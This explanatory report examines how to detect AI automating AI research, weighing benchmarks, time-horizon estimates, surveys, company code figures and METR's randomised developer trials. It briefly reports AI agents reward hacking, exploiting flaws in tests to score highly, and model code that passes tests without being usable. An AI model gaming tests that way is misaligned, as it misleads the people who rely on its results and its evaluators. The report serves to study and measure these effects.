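# Combining conflicting evidence into an early warning of automated AI research

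## What the warning is about and what each source measures

AI R&D automation is the use of AI to do parts of AI development, from writing code to choosing experiments. AI companies already use their own models this way. If this speeds up AI progress, better models arrive sooner and help more, which may speed up progress further. Developers, governments and forecasters want to know early whether this is happening. Their evidence comes from benchmarks, randomised trials, surveys, companies' records of their own work, and measures of overall AI progress.

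The results from these sources differ widely. In early 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. They took 19% longer to finish tasks when they used AI, but believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster, according to an episode of the podcast Complex Systems, *The great developer speed-up, with Joel Becker of METR*. A year later METR surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimates across three versions of the question were that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. By then, the typical engineer at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. AP (2026) reported in November that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

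Part of the disagreement is real. Another part arises because the figures measure different things.

### The stages of AI research

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into four stages. Researchers first come up with ideas, such as a new technique that might improve a model or a possible cause of an odd behaviour, and decide which to pursue. They then design experiments, which mostly means writing and debugging code and generating or collecting data. Next they run the experiments. A small one may take a single command, but a large one has to be spread over many machines while someone watches for failures and steps in. Finally, they analyse the results, which suggest new ideas.

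AI's share of the work differs by stage and is largest in writing code. In analysis, AI systems draw charts and look for patterns across many runs. There is less evidence on choosing ideas, though Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, sometimes more accurately than human experts. Anthropic wrote in mid-2026 that Claude could match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps persisted in choosing goals. These differences matter for measurement because speeding up one stage moves the bottleneck to another. Anthropic expects human review to become the limit on AI development if engineers cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it.

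The warning needs to come early because waiting until automation is complete, and therefore obvious, could leave too little time to respond. At a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, experts discussed scenarios in which highly automated research accelerates dramatically and produces extremely dangerous systems. They disagreed about how likely this was, but CSET judged the possibility serious enough to call for preparation now. Companies also tend to use new models internally before releasing them, so the public sees the effects late. Chan and colleagues add that institutions take years to respond to a new technology, and that safety research may be harder to accelerate than capabilities research because safety is harder to measure. For similar reasons, Anthropic has set its own alarm at a doubling of the pace of progress because of AI, a level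 meant to catch a feedback loop in its early stages.

CSET also reported that collecting more data would not resolve the disagreement between experts who expect an explosion and those who expect a plateau. The two groups hold different assumptions about how AI research works, and each can fit the same new figures into its own view.

### Five quantities

*Capability* is what an AI system can do when given a task under test conditions, and benchmarks measure it. A high score doesn't show whether anyone uses the model for such work or how much checking the results need. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, passed the thresholds set at eight hours of expert work on every task in one suite of research tests. Anthropic still judged, from daily use, that the model was not close to replacing the company's research scientists and engineers.

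*Task speedup* is how much less time a given task takes with AI than without it. The 2025 trial measured task speedup, which is also what most people seem to have in mind when asked how much AI helps them. *Value uplift* is how much more valuable a person's total work is with AI than without it, whatever tasks they choose. The two measures differ because AI changes which tasks people choose, an effect known as task substitution.

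METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for a project's data. The dashboard would have taken far longer by hand, so the task speedup is large. But it is not very important to the project, and the researcher might well have skipped it without AI. Such tasks can greatly distort the total speedup. Suppose an academic spends a tenth of the week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI, and AI makes no difference to the rest of the work. Doing the whole week's work by hand would take 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 weeks. Measured by time saved, the website alone makes the academic look almost four times as productive. METR uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for tasks that people take on only because AI has made them quick.

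The gap can be calculated in simple cases. In an example from METR (2026), an engineer divides an eight-hour day equally between documents and pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase), each of which takes an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request but doesn't change the time for a document. The old day's work, four of each, now takes six hours, an uplift of 33%. If the engineer still divides the day equally, the new day yields four documents and eight pull requests, which would have taken twelve hours without AI, an uplift of 50%. The uplift in value lies between the two, and is 41% if value is the square root of documents times pull requests. If a pull request originally takes five hours and AI makes it five times faster, the gap widens, with uplifts of 67% for the old day's work, 124% in value and 200% for the new day's work.

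This ordering holds when people know how much AI helps with each task and divide their time accordingly. It can fail when people misjudge how much AI helps or use it because they enjoy it. Substitution also affects experiments. Developers in a later trial told METR (2026) that they attempted different types of task with AI agents, so the time differences in that trial may not correspond to differences in value.

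*Researcher uplift* is the factor by which AI multiplies a researcher's effective output, with computing power held fixed. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt defines it as the speedup at which a company would be indifferent between keeping AI and having all its staff work that many times faster without it. The speedup applies to everything the staff do, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. Greenblatt calls this serial labour acceleration, to distinguish it from the parallel kind, in which the company gets several times as many people. Having ten times as many staff is worth much less than having the same staff work ten times as fast.

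The *pace multiplier* is the rate of AI progress now divided by the rate in a stated earlier period. The doubling at Anthropic is a pace multiplier from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which compared the twelve months to October 2026 with the twelve months before. A pace multiplier includes every cause of faster progress, including more staff and more computing power, while AI R&D acceleration is only the part that AI causes. Anthropic therefore uses overall pace mainly to rule acceleration out, because if progress has not sped up, AI is presumably not speeding it up. That inference could still be wrong if a shortage of some other input hides a real contribution from AI.

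### From researcher uplift to pace

Faster researchers do not make research faster in the same proportion, because they also need computing power ("compute") for their experiments. Greenblatt suggests a simple rule for combining the two:

pace = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Labour here is researcher uplift, compute is the growth in computing power for experiments, and both start at 1. The exponents add to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles the pace. Doubling labour alone multiplies it by only 2^0.55, or about 1.46.

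Thomas Kwa of METR applied Greenblatt's rule to Anthropic's code output. He assumed that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, that a line of code is worth as much now as it was then, and that AI helps with nothing else. Under these assumptions, in a standard economic model, writing eight times as much code makes a researcher 8^0.5, or about 2.83, times as productive. By Greenblatt's rule, that raises the pace to about 1.77 times what it was. Doubling the pace would take about 3.5 times the labour.

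In this formula, pace means the pace of algorithmic progress, the discovery of better methods. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and the rest to larger training runs, which do not grow when researchers work faster. Doubling overall progress would therefore require algorithms to improve 2.5 times as fast, which takes about 5.3 times the labour. Kwa estimates how much uplift would trigger Anthropic's twofold threshold using the 3.5 figure, which is the labour needed to double algorithmic progress alone. Because the threshold concerns overall AI progress, 5.3 is the better figure by Greenblatt's estimate.

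The exponents themselves are guesses. Greenblatt considers 0.7 and 0.3 for labour "somewhat plausible" too, and the choice makes a large difference:

| Exponent on labour | Algorithmic pace with 2.83 times the labour | Labour needed to double algorithmic pace | Labour needed to double overall pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.07 | 2.7 times | 3.7 times |
| 0.55 | 1.77 | 3.5 times | 5.3 times |
| 0.3 | 1.37 | 10 times | 21 times |

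Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives labour and compute equal weight and estimates that doubling the overall pace of research takes four to nine times the labour. She then raises the figure to perhaps ten because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the uplift in labour has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Greenblatt's rule does not include this effect.

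A stronger compute bottleneck would lower the exponent and could also put a ceiling on the pace. In Greenblatt's rule, adding labour always raises the pace, though by less and less. In models where labour cannot easily replace compute, the pace approaches a ceiling however much labour a company adds. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* plots a mild case, with a ceiling at about 32 times the starting pace. The same kind of formula with equal weights and a much stronger bottleneck (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5) has a ceiling at twice the starting pace, and 2.83 times the labour raises the pace to 1.48 times its starting level.

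Historical data have not settled which model is right. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied how four AI companies divided their spending between staff and compute from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies shifted towards it, which suggests that it can replace labour (the estimated elasticity of substitution was 2.58). But the largest models also grew, so the price of an experiment near their size rose faster than wages. When compute is measured by how many of these experiments it can run, the estimated elasticity is about zero, which suggests that labour and compute are needed together in nearly fixed proportions. Both estimates use 27 yearly observations and assume that every company always spent a third as much compute on research as on training, a ratio taken from one report about OpenAI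 in 2024.

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland use a thought experiment to argue against a tight bottleneck. They imagine an AI company with the same compute as today's but fewer researchers and much less time. Anyone who expects this company to make much less algorithmic progress, they argue, should also expect a company with many fast automated researchers to make much more. The argument is persuasive against the claim that labour hardly matters today, but weaker on what happens at ten or a hundred times today's labour, where progress could still hit a ceiling.

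### Which disagreements remain

Several of the opening figures are compatible because they measure different quantities. One engineer could merge eight times as much code, do today's tasks in a third of the time and produce twice the value, if much of the new code is wordy or of little use. METR's respondents reported a gap between speed and value, with a median speed gain of 3 and a value gain of at most 2. Taken at face value, eight times the code implies a factor of 1.77 for algorithmic progress under Greenblatt's rule and about 1.5 for AI progress overall, which is less than a doubling.

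Other differences remain even where the sources measure the same quantity, or nearly the same one. The developers in the 2025 trial misjudged how long they spent on their own tasks, which is what the trial measured. Estimates for Anthropic in the spring of 2026 also diverge. In a March poll, research staff at Anthropic put their output at a median of 4 times what it would have been without AI. Kwa's central estimate, based on the code figures for the second quarter, is about 2.5. Greenblatt's is about 1.55, with low confidence. Under Greenblatt's rule, these give an algorithmic pace of 2.1, 1.7 and 1.3, so the alarm could be nearly due or some way off, depending on the estimate. If AI alone had then doubled Anthropic's overall pace by October, researcher uplift would have had to reach about 5 or more. Either it rose very steeply within months, or at least one of these estimates is wrong.

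Estimates go wrong in three basic ways. The first is random error, which is variation due to chance. Another 16 developers, or the same ones in another month, would have given a somewhat different result. Random error shrinks as the sample grows. The 2025 trial also recorded how much more code people wrote when they could use AI, but only ten developers had usable data, so Kwa could only narrow the factor to between 1.22 and 2.57.

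Bias is error that pushes an estimate in one direction and does not shrink as the sample grows. If people tend to overrate the help they get from AI, a survey of 30,000 will overestimate it as much as a survey of 300, but will look more precise. Differences in who chooses to reply can also bias a survey. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part in its survey, and if enthusiasts reply more readily, sending more emails will not correct the imbalance. Sometimes we know the direction of a bias but not its size. Anthropic itself calls the eightfold code figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

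Indirectness is a mismatch between the people, tools or outcomes studied and those the question is about. The 2025 trial may be right about experienced open-source developers using the tools of that spring and still be a poor guide to Anthropic's researchers using the models of late 2026. Anthropic's code records cover the right people using current tools, but they count lines of code, whereas the question is how fast AI is improving.

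## Benchmarks of AI research skills

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Benchmarks are useful for early warning mainly because evaluators can test a new model within weeks of getting access to it, before any effect on a company's research could appear in surveys or output records. The tasks have to resemble AI development to be relevant to research automation. Human experts also have to attempt them under the same conditions, because a raw score doesn't show whether a model could do an expert's job.

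### RE-Bench and the logic of early warning

In November 2024, METR released *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues), a benchmark of AI research skills with seven machine-learning tasks. One task is to speed up a kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics chip. Another is to fine-tune GPT-2, an old language model, to answer questions. Every participant, human or AI, received a starting solution, a machine with one to six H100 graphics chips and a way to check the score while working.

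The human results come from 61 experts, who made 71 attempts of eight hours each. They made some progress in 82% of the attempts and matched or beat a strong reference solution in 24%. This spread matters because a task can't separate strong participants from weak ones if everyone fails or everyone reaches the top.

Whether the AI agents or the experts did better depended on the time allowed. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead. With 32 hours, split across several attempts of which only the best counted, the experts scored twice as high as the agents. The agents, which ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview, submitted solutions more than ten times as fast as people did, which helped them when time was short. Most of their solutions scored close to zero, but a few were excellent, and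 one kernel was faster than anything the nine experts on that task produced.

Wijk and colleagues reasoned that if AI agents do much worse than experts with the same resources, they probably can't automate the experts' work. Matching the experts wouldn't show that agents can automate it, because RE-Bench's seven tasks have a smaller scope, clearer goals and quicker feedback than real research engineering. RE-Bench could therefore help to rule out automation only while agents still did much worse than the experts.

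### How the time horizon works

Scores on seven tasks are hard to compare with scores on any other test. METR's later measure, the time horizon, places all tasks on one scale, the time they take people to complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure.

METR first pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs an AI agent six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Reviewers look for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates success to task length. In its simplest form the curve is

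p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here p is the chance that the agent succeeds at a task that takes people t hours, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which p is one half. If h is 12 hours and b is 1, the agent succeeds at 80% of three-hour tasks, 50% of 12-hour tasks and 25% of 36-hour tasks, so its "80% horizon" is three hours.

A 12-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent can work unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average, and results vary widely between tasks of the same length. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are also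 those of newcomers, such as a contractor who has never seen a project and may need 12 hours for something that its regular engineers would finish much sooner.

The time horizon also varies between fields. METR found similar horizons for mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight.

### Why long horizons are hard to measure

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time. The best models then had a horizon of about an hour, and the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth has since been faster. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, reports a doubling every four months on METR's plot as it stood before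 the November 2026 update.

Time horizon estimates for single models have become very uncertain. For Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, METR first estimated 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which followed two and a half months later, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The point estimate more than doubled between the two models, but the intervals overlap widely. The comparison is somewhat firmer than either figure alone because some errors affect both models alike. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

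Saturation makes METR's estimates for the strongest models uncertain. To find the 50% point, METR needs tasks that a model fails about as often as it completes. Once a model solves most of the suite, the estimate depends on a handful of the longest tasks, and the curve may cross 50% at task lengths where the suite has too few tasks to check it. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the suite in January, which cut the upper bound for Opus 4.5 from more than four times the central estimate to 2.3 times. Even so, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the others.

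New long tasks are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost over a million dollars, not counting the cost of designing the tasks. A high reliability standard would cost even more, because to measure a 99% horizon, METR would need about 300 very different tasks in each band of task length, with almost no faulty ones.

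The trend is more robust than the individual estimates. If every human time is too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor and the doubling time does not change. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human times included, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the timed workers were unusually fast or slow, so a 12-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours.

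An error that grows with task length is more serious, because it can look like acceleration. If METR's estimates for the long tasks are double the true times, models will appear to gain an extra doubling as they begin to solve those tasks. The estimates could instead be too low if METR gave the hardest tasks to its fastest workers, which ErnestScribbler could not check without further data. An early warning depends on recent changes in the trend, which are measured on the tasks with the least reliable time estimates.

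*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's evaluations in November with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, while models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

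### Research judgement

Two sets of tests from autumn 2026 examined judgement and gave different impressions. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well a model chooses experiments and draws conclusions from them. To keep coding skill from affecting the result, it split the work between two agents. The Researcher, the model or person under test, describes experiments in words. The Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on one H100 chip and reports back. Each run can use up to 40 hours of chip time.

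The benchmark has eight unpublished tasks, including selecting training data, training language models and making models resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task, after 4 to 16 hours of paid reading on the subject, and the best attempt became the baseline. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results.

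The main measure is the compute multiplier. If the best expert uses 40 hours of chip time to reach a score and the model uses 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Most of the uncertainty comes from having only eight tasks, since a model's multiplier often differs between tasks by orders of magnitude.

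The compute multiplier of the best models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025, and every 3.0 months after that (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). Jaffe and Sherburn also compared final scores, regardless of how much chip time a run had used, and found steady improvement, with a doubling every 14.6 months and no significant break. An observer who had only the compute figures would therefore report a sudden acceleration that the final scores don't show.

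The same runs can show both a small advantage in quality and a large saving in compute. If scores rise slowly near the end of a run, a model that finishes slightly ahead of the expert may have passed the expert's final score many hours earlier, using much less compute. Which measure matters more depends on whether AI companies mainly need known kinds of improvement sooner or better results than they could otherwise reach.

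The choice also strongly affects forecasts. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the three-month trend into the AI Futures Model, which projects how AI might speed up its own development, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that the trend will continue and that it applies to research at the leading companies as well as to single-chip tasks.

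The transcripts show some weaknesses in the models despite their high multipliers. The strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. Jaffe and Sherburn also had a Claude model classify 540 final submissions by novelty, and it found none with a component that was new to the literature. The experts' submissions had none either, so the finding doesn't show that the models are less original than these experts. It also doesn't show how models would do on problems that need a new idea.

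The results of METR's November tests were less favourable. In one test, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. The researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newer models such as Opus 5.5 were rated "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The bar is presumably lower than the standard METR would require to use an evaluation.

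The contrast could arise because TasteVal gives the Researcher a problem and a score to improve, whereas someone who designs an evaluation has to decide what is worth measuring and can learn whether the result is good only from other people's opinions. Jaffe and Sherburn tested part of this explanation by withholding the scoring method on four tasks. The compute multiplier of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of Opus 4.5 from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few tasks, neither drop is statistically significant, and the lower figures probably understate the models' skill relative to the experts, who had the score available. Still, a clear score seems to account for a good part of the models' success.

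Judgement is hard to benchmark even when people provide the answers. In August 2026, Anthropic published a test with 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The model has to pick the proposal in each pair that experienced researchers prefer. Anthropic selected pairs on which people tended to agree, but estimates that human researchers match the test's answers only 77% of the time. When a model disagrees with an answer, the model may be wrong, or the raters may have undervalued the proposal it picked. TasteVal avoids this problem by taking its answers from the results of experiments, but it covers only questions that experiments can settle in a few hours on one chip.

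### Which way the errors run

Benchmarks make models look more useful than they are, partly because the tasks are well specified, as the TasteVal variant suggests. Automatic scoring has the same effect. METR reported in August 2025 that AI systems often produce code that scores well but isn't ready for use, because of poor formatting, missing tests or low quality. This may partly explain why developers gained less from AI in trials than benchmark scores had led people to expect. Undetected reward hacking also raises scores.

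Companies can also train for what benchmarks measure. If a computer can grade a task, a company can use similar tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives rewards for correct answers. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the research group Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. It therefore cautions that the acceleration may not extend to other work. A model may also have seen the test itself during training, which is called contamination. Wijk and colleagues published RE-Bench's tasks and the agents' transcripts, so later models could have trained on them. Jaffe and Sherburn kept theirs private for this reason.

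Other features make models look less useful than they are. Evaluators may not get a model's best performance, a problem known as weak elicitation. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think longer between experiments, its multiplier rose by an estimated 38%, though the interval includes no gain. They spent about a thirtieth as much on each run of Opus 5.5 as on an expert's, and a larger budget might have improved the results. They also compared each model's average run with the best expert attempt, a harder standard than a typical expert's attempt.

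Benchmarks can understate AI abilities. METR leaves out failed human attempts when it estimates time horizons. ErnestScribbler found that including them raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, since a failed attempt is evidence that a task takes longer. Saturation also hides further improvement once a model nears the top score on a test. Most benchmarks test AI alone, and METR's suite has no tasks with repeated exchanges between a person and the model, although a short correction from a colleague might rescue a run that would otherwise fail.

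These errors may not cancel out. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's results with figures OpenAI and Google published for their own internal work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. These ratios are rough because the METR figures are projected from a capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and the companies may have based task times on staff who already knew the projects. But the gap is far larger than the corrections of 28% to 47% for failed human attempts or 38% for longer thinking, which suggests benchmarks on balance overstate how long a task AI can handle in real research.

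A constant error would still leave the trend usable. In TasteVal, withholding the score reduced the multipliers of an older and a newer model by similar proportions, with no sign of a change in the rate of growth. In Naam's comparison, however, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolated one. If that continues, benchmarks exaggerate the speed of progress as well as its level.

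### From capability to speedup

Even a perfectly accurate benchmark doesn't measure how much checking a model's work needs, which can determine whether AI saves any time. Suppose a task takes an engineer ten hours by hand and a model succeeds at it half the time. If prompting the model and checking its work take two hours, and the engineer does the task by hand whenever the model fails, the average is 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 7 hours. If prompting and checking take six hours, the benchmark score is the same, but the average is 11 hours, which is longer than doing the task without AI.

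To turn a time horizon into a research speedup, METR would need records of how long people spend prompting, waiting, checking and writing code themselves. Longer horizons don't necessarily reduce human work in proportion, because a model that needs help half as often may fail in more complicated ways, so that each intervention takes longer. Some work is worth handing to a model only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time, because errors do serious harm or are hard to spot.

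High scores are therefore a reason to look for acceleration in other data, but they can't establish that it is happening. Low scores remain more informative, as the reasoning behind RE-Bench implied, provided that evaluators have tried hard to elicit the model's best performance. METR's evaluation-design task is currently useful in this way, because AI is unlikely to be doing that part of research unaided while METR's researchers find nothing they would use in the models' proposals. But the best models went from clearly below the bar to borderline above it in about a year, so the task may soon stop ruling much out.

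## Randomised trials of AI assistance

A trial of AI assistance compares people working with a model to people working without one. Unlike a benchmark score, the result includes the time people spend writing prompts, waiting and correcting mistakes. Researchers often call these trials uplift studies, although *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because it implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always support.

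It is hard to tell from records of ordinary work whether AI saves time, because developers choose when to use it. If they mostly use it on easy tasks, AI will appear to save time even if it has no effect. Random assignment removes that choice. The developer lists some tasks, and a coin flip decides whether AI is allowed on each one. Over many tasks, the two groups become alike in difficulty, urgency and everything else that affects time, including things nobody thought to record. If the average times then differ by more than chance would explain, the rule about AI must be the cause.

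Random assignment makes the comparison fair for the tasks and developers in the trial, but it doesn't make them representative of others. Developers also know which tasks allow AI, and this may change how they work. They can choose not to use AI even when it is allowed, so the trial measures the effect of allowing AI rather than using it. Because developers list the tasks in advance, the result measures task speedup, the change in how quickly they finish those tasks, rather than value uplift, the change in the value of what they produce.

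### METR's trial of early 2025

Earlier experiments mostly found that AI made programmers faster. Peng and colleagues reported a 56% speedup in 2023, but their participants only had to write a very basic web server. Becker, Rush and colleagues objected in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) that this task is unlike most software work and probably similar to much of the models' training data. Experiments in real workplaces had counted lines of code or pull requests. Both can rise without any gain in productivity, because AI writes wordier code or people split their work into smaller pieces.

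METR's trial used real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, which the developers chose themselves and described before a coin flip decided whether they could use AI. The 16 developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour. Before each coin flip, the developer forecast how long the task would take with AI and without it. The developer then did the work, usually while recording the screen, and sent the code to another contributor for review. The reported time included making any changes the reviewer asked for. The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, and the tasks took two hours on average. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

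Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with an interval from 2% to 39% longer. The estimate comes from the equation

log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F

Here T is the time a task took, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and AI is 1 if the rule allowed AI and 0 if it didn't. The change in time is e^β − 1, so an increase of 19% corresponds to a β of about 0.17. The forecasts matter because the AI group happened to get slightly harder tasks, with an average forecast of 116 minutes, against 106 in the other group. Comparing average times without adjusting for this difference gives an increase of 34%.

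The developers had expected the opposite. Their forecasts implied that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still estimated a cut of 20%. Economics experts predicted a cut of 39%, and machine learning experts predicted 38%. Although the developers misjudged the overall effect, they could tell which tasks would take longest, and AI didn't slow them down on tasks where they forecast a saving of at least a third.

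METR (2025) regarded the gap between developers' beliefs and the measured result as a firmer finding than the slowdown itself, and considered making it the headline. The confidence interval for the slowdown nearly reaches zero, but it is far from the 20% saving developers believed they had made. METR also expected the gap to hold in more settings than the exact size of the slowdown. Surveys rely on the same kind of judgement, so they may be wrong in the same way.

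### Explaining the slowdown

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. Developers overrated AI, so they may have used it when it didn't help. They knew their projects very well, which left less for AI to add. The projects were large and complex. The models were unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to AI code. Finally, the models lacked knowledge that wasn't written down, such as which odd line of code had to stay to support older versions.

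The screen recordings fit this account. With AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output. The explanations are tentative because the trial was too small to test each one separately. If they are right, they also help explain anecdotes of large gains, since someone who starts a small new project or works in unfamiliar code faces few of these obstacles.

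The result also seemed to conflict with benchmarks, on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour. To investigate, METR (2025) had the model work alone on 18 tasks from two of the trial's projects. The tasks had taken people 1.3 hours on average. The model's code passed the projects' own tests in 38% of runs, about as expected from its time horizon. METR then reviewed 15 of the results by hand and found none ready to merge. All four that had passed the projects' tests lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation.

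However, unfinished work can't be the whole explanation. METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make the model's code ready to merge, about half the time the whole task had taken by hand, so on that figure alone AI should have saved time. The rest of the loss presumably came from prompting, waiting and working out what was wrong with the code. METR calls the estimate very rough, and the people who made it had not written the original code, so the true repair time could be longer.

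The slowdown persisted in several checks. When Becker and colleagues measured task time from screen recordings, they found an increase of 25%, compared with 24% from reported times on the same tasks. Some developers left assigned tasks unfinished, but the increase was still 21% among those who finished all of theirs.

A lack of practice is harder to rule out. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. Their results didn't improve over the first 50 hours of use, but the one developer with more than 50 hours was faster with AI. A second developer later told METR that they had over 100 hours of experience, more than they had reported. AI had slowed that developer down, so the two results together show roughly no effect.

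The choice of tasks may also have hidden some of AI's benefit. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalls not submitting tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI. The participant also left out large, open-ended new projects, where AI might have helped more, and thought it would be a mistake to cite the result even three months later. Most of the tasks date from February and March 2025, so the trial measured how the tools of that time affected one kind of work.

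### The trial that began in August 2025

METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) called the method "promising for early warning of AI R&D automation". In August METR began a larger trial, with 57 developers, 143 projects and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the early-2025 trial, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. The table gives METR's (2026) figures for the change in task time when developers could use AI. Negative figures mean faster work.

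| Trial and developers | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Cutting the time by 18% makes work about 1.22 times as fast. Even a 38% cut, the most favourable end of that interval, makes it only 1.6 times as fast. Both August intervals also include a slowdown.

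The change in AI's effect since early 2025 is somewhat clearer than its current size. If the figures for the 16 original developers and the 10 returning ones were independent, the time taken with AI relative to the time without it would have fallen by about 31% between the trials, with an interval from roughly 5% to 50%. This estimate is rough because the same ten people were in both trials and may not be typical of the sixteen. The small effect for new developers is puzzling because many explanations for the early slowdown would predict larger gains on smaller and newer projects, but the intervals are so wide that the difference could be chance.

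METR considers these data an unreliable signal, mainly because of which developers and tasks were missing (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*). More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those surveyed, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so the extra refusals don't all reflect better AI.

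Leaving tasks out of a trial can affect its result. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take four hours without AI, and keeps the three best suited to AI out of the trial.

| Tasks | Hours each by hand | Hours each with AI | In the trial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 4 | 5 | Yes |
| 3 to 6 | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| 7 | 4 | 3 | Yes |
| 8 to 10 | 4 | 1 | No |

All ten tasks take 40 hours by hand and 32 with AI, a saving of 20%. The seven in the trial take 28 hours by hand and 29 with AI, an increase of about 4%. A trial of these seven would therefore show a small slowdown, even if it properly randomised which tasks were done with AI.

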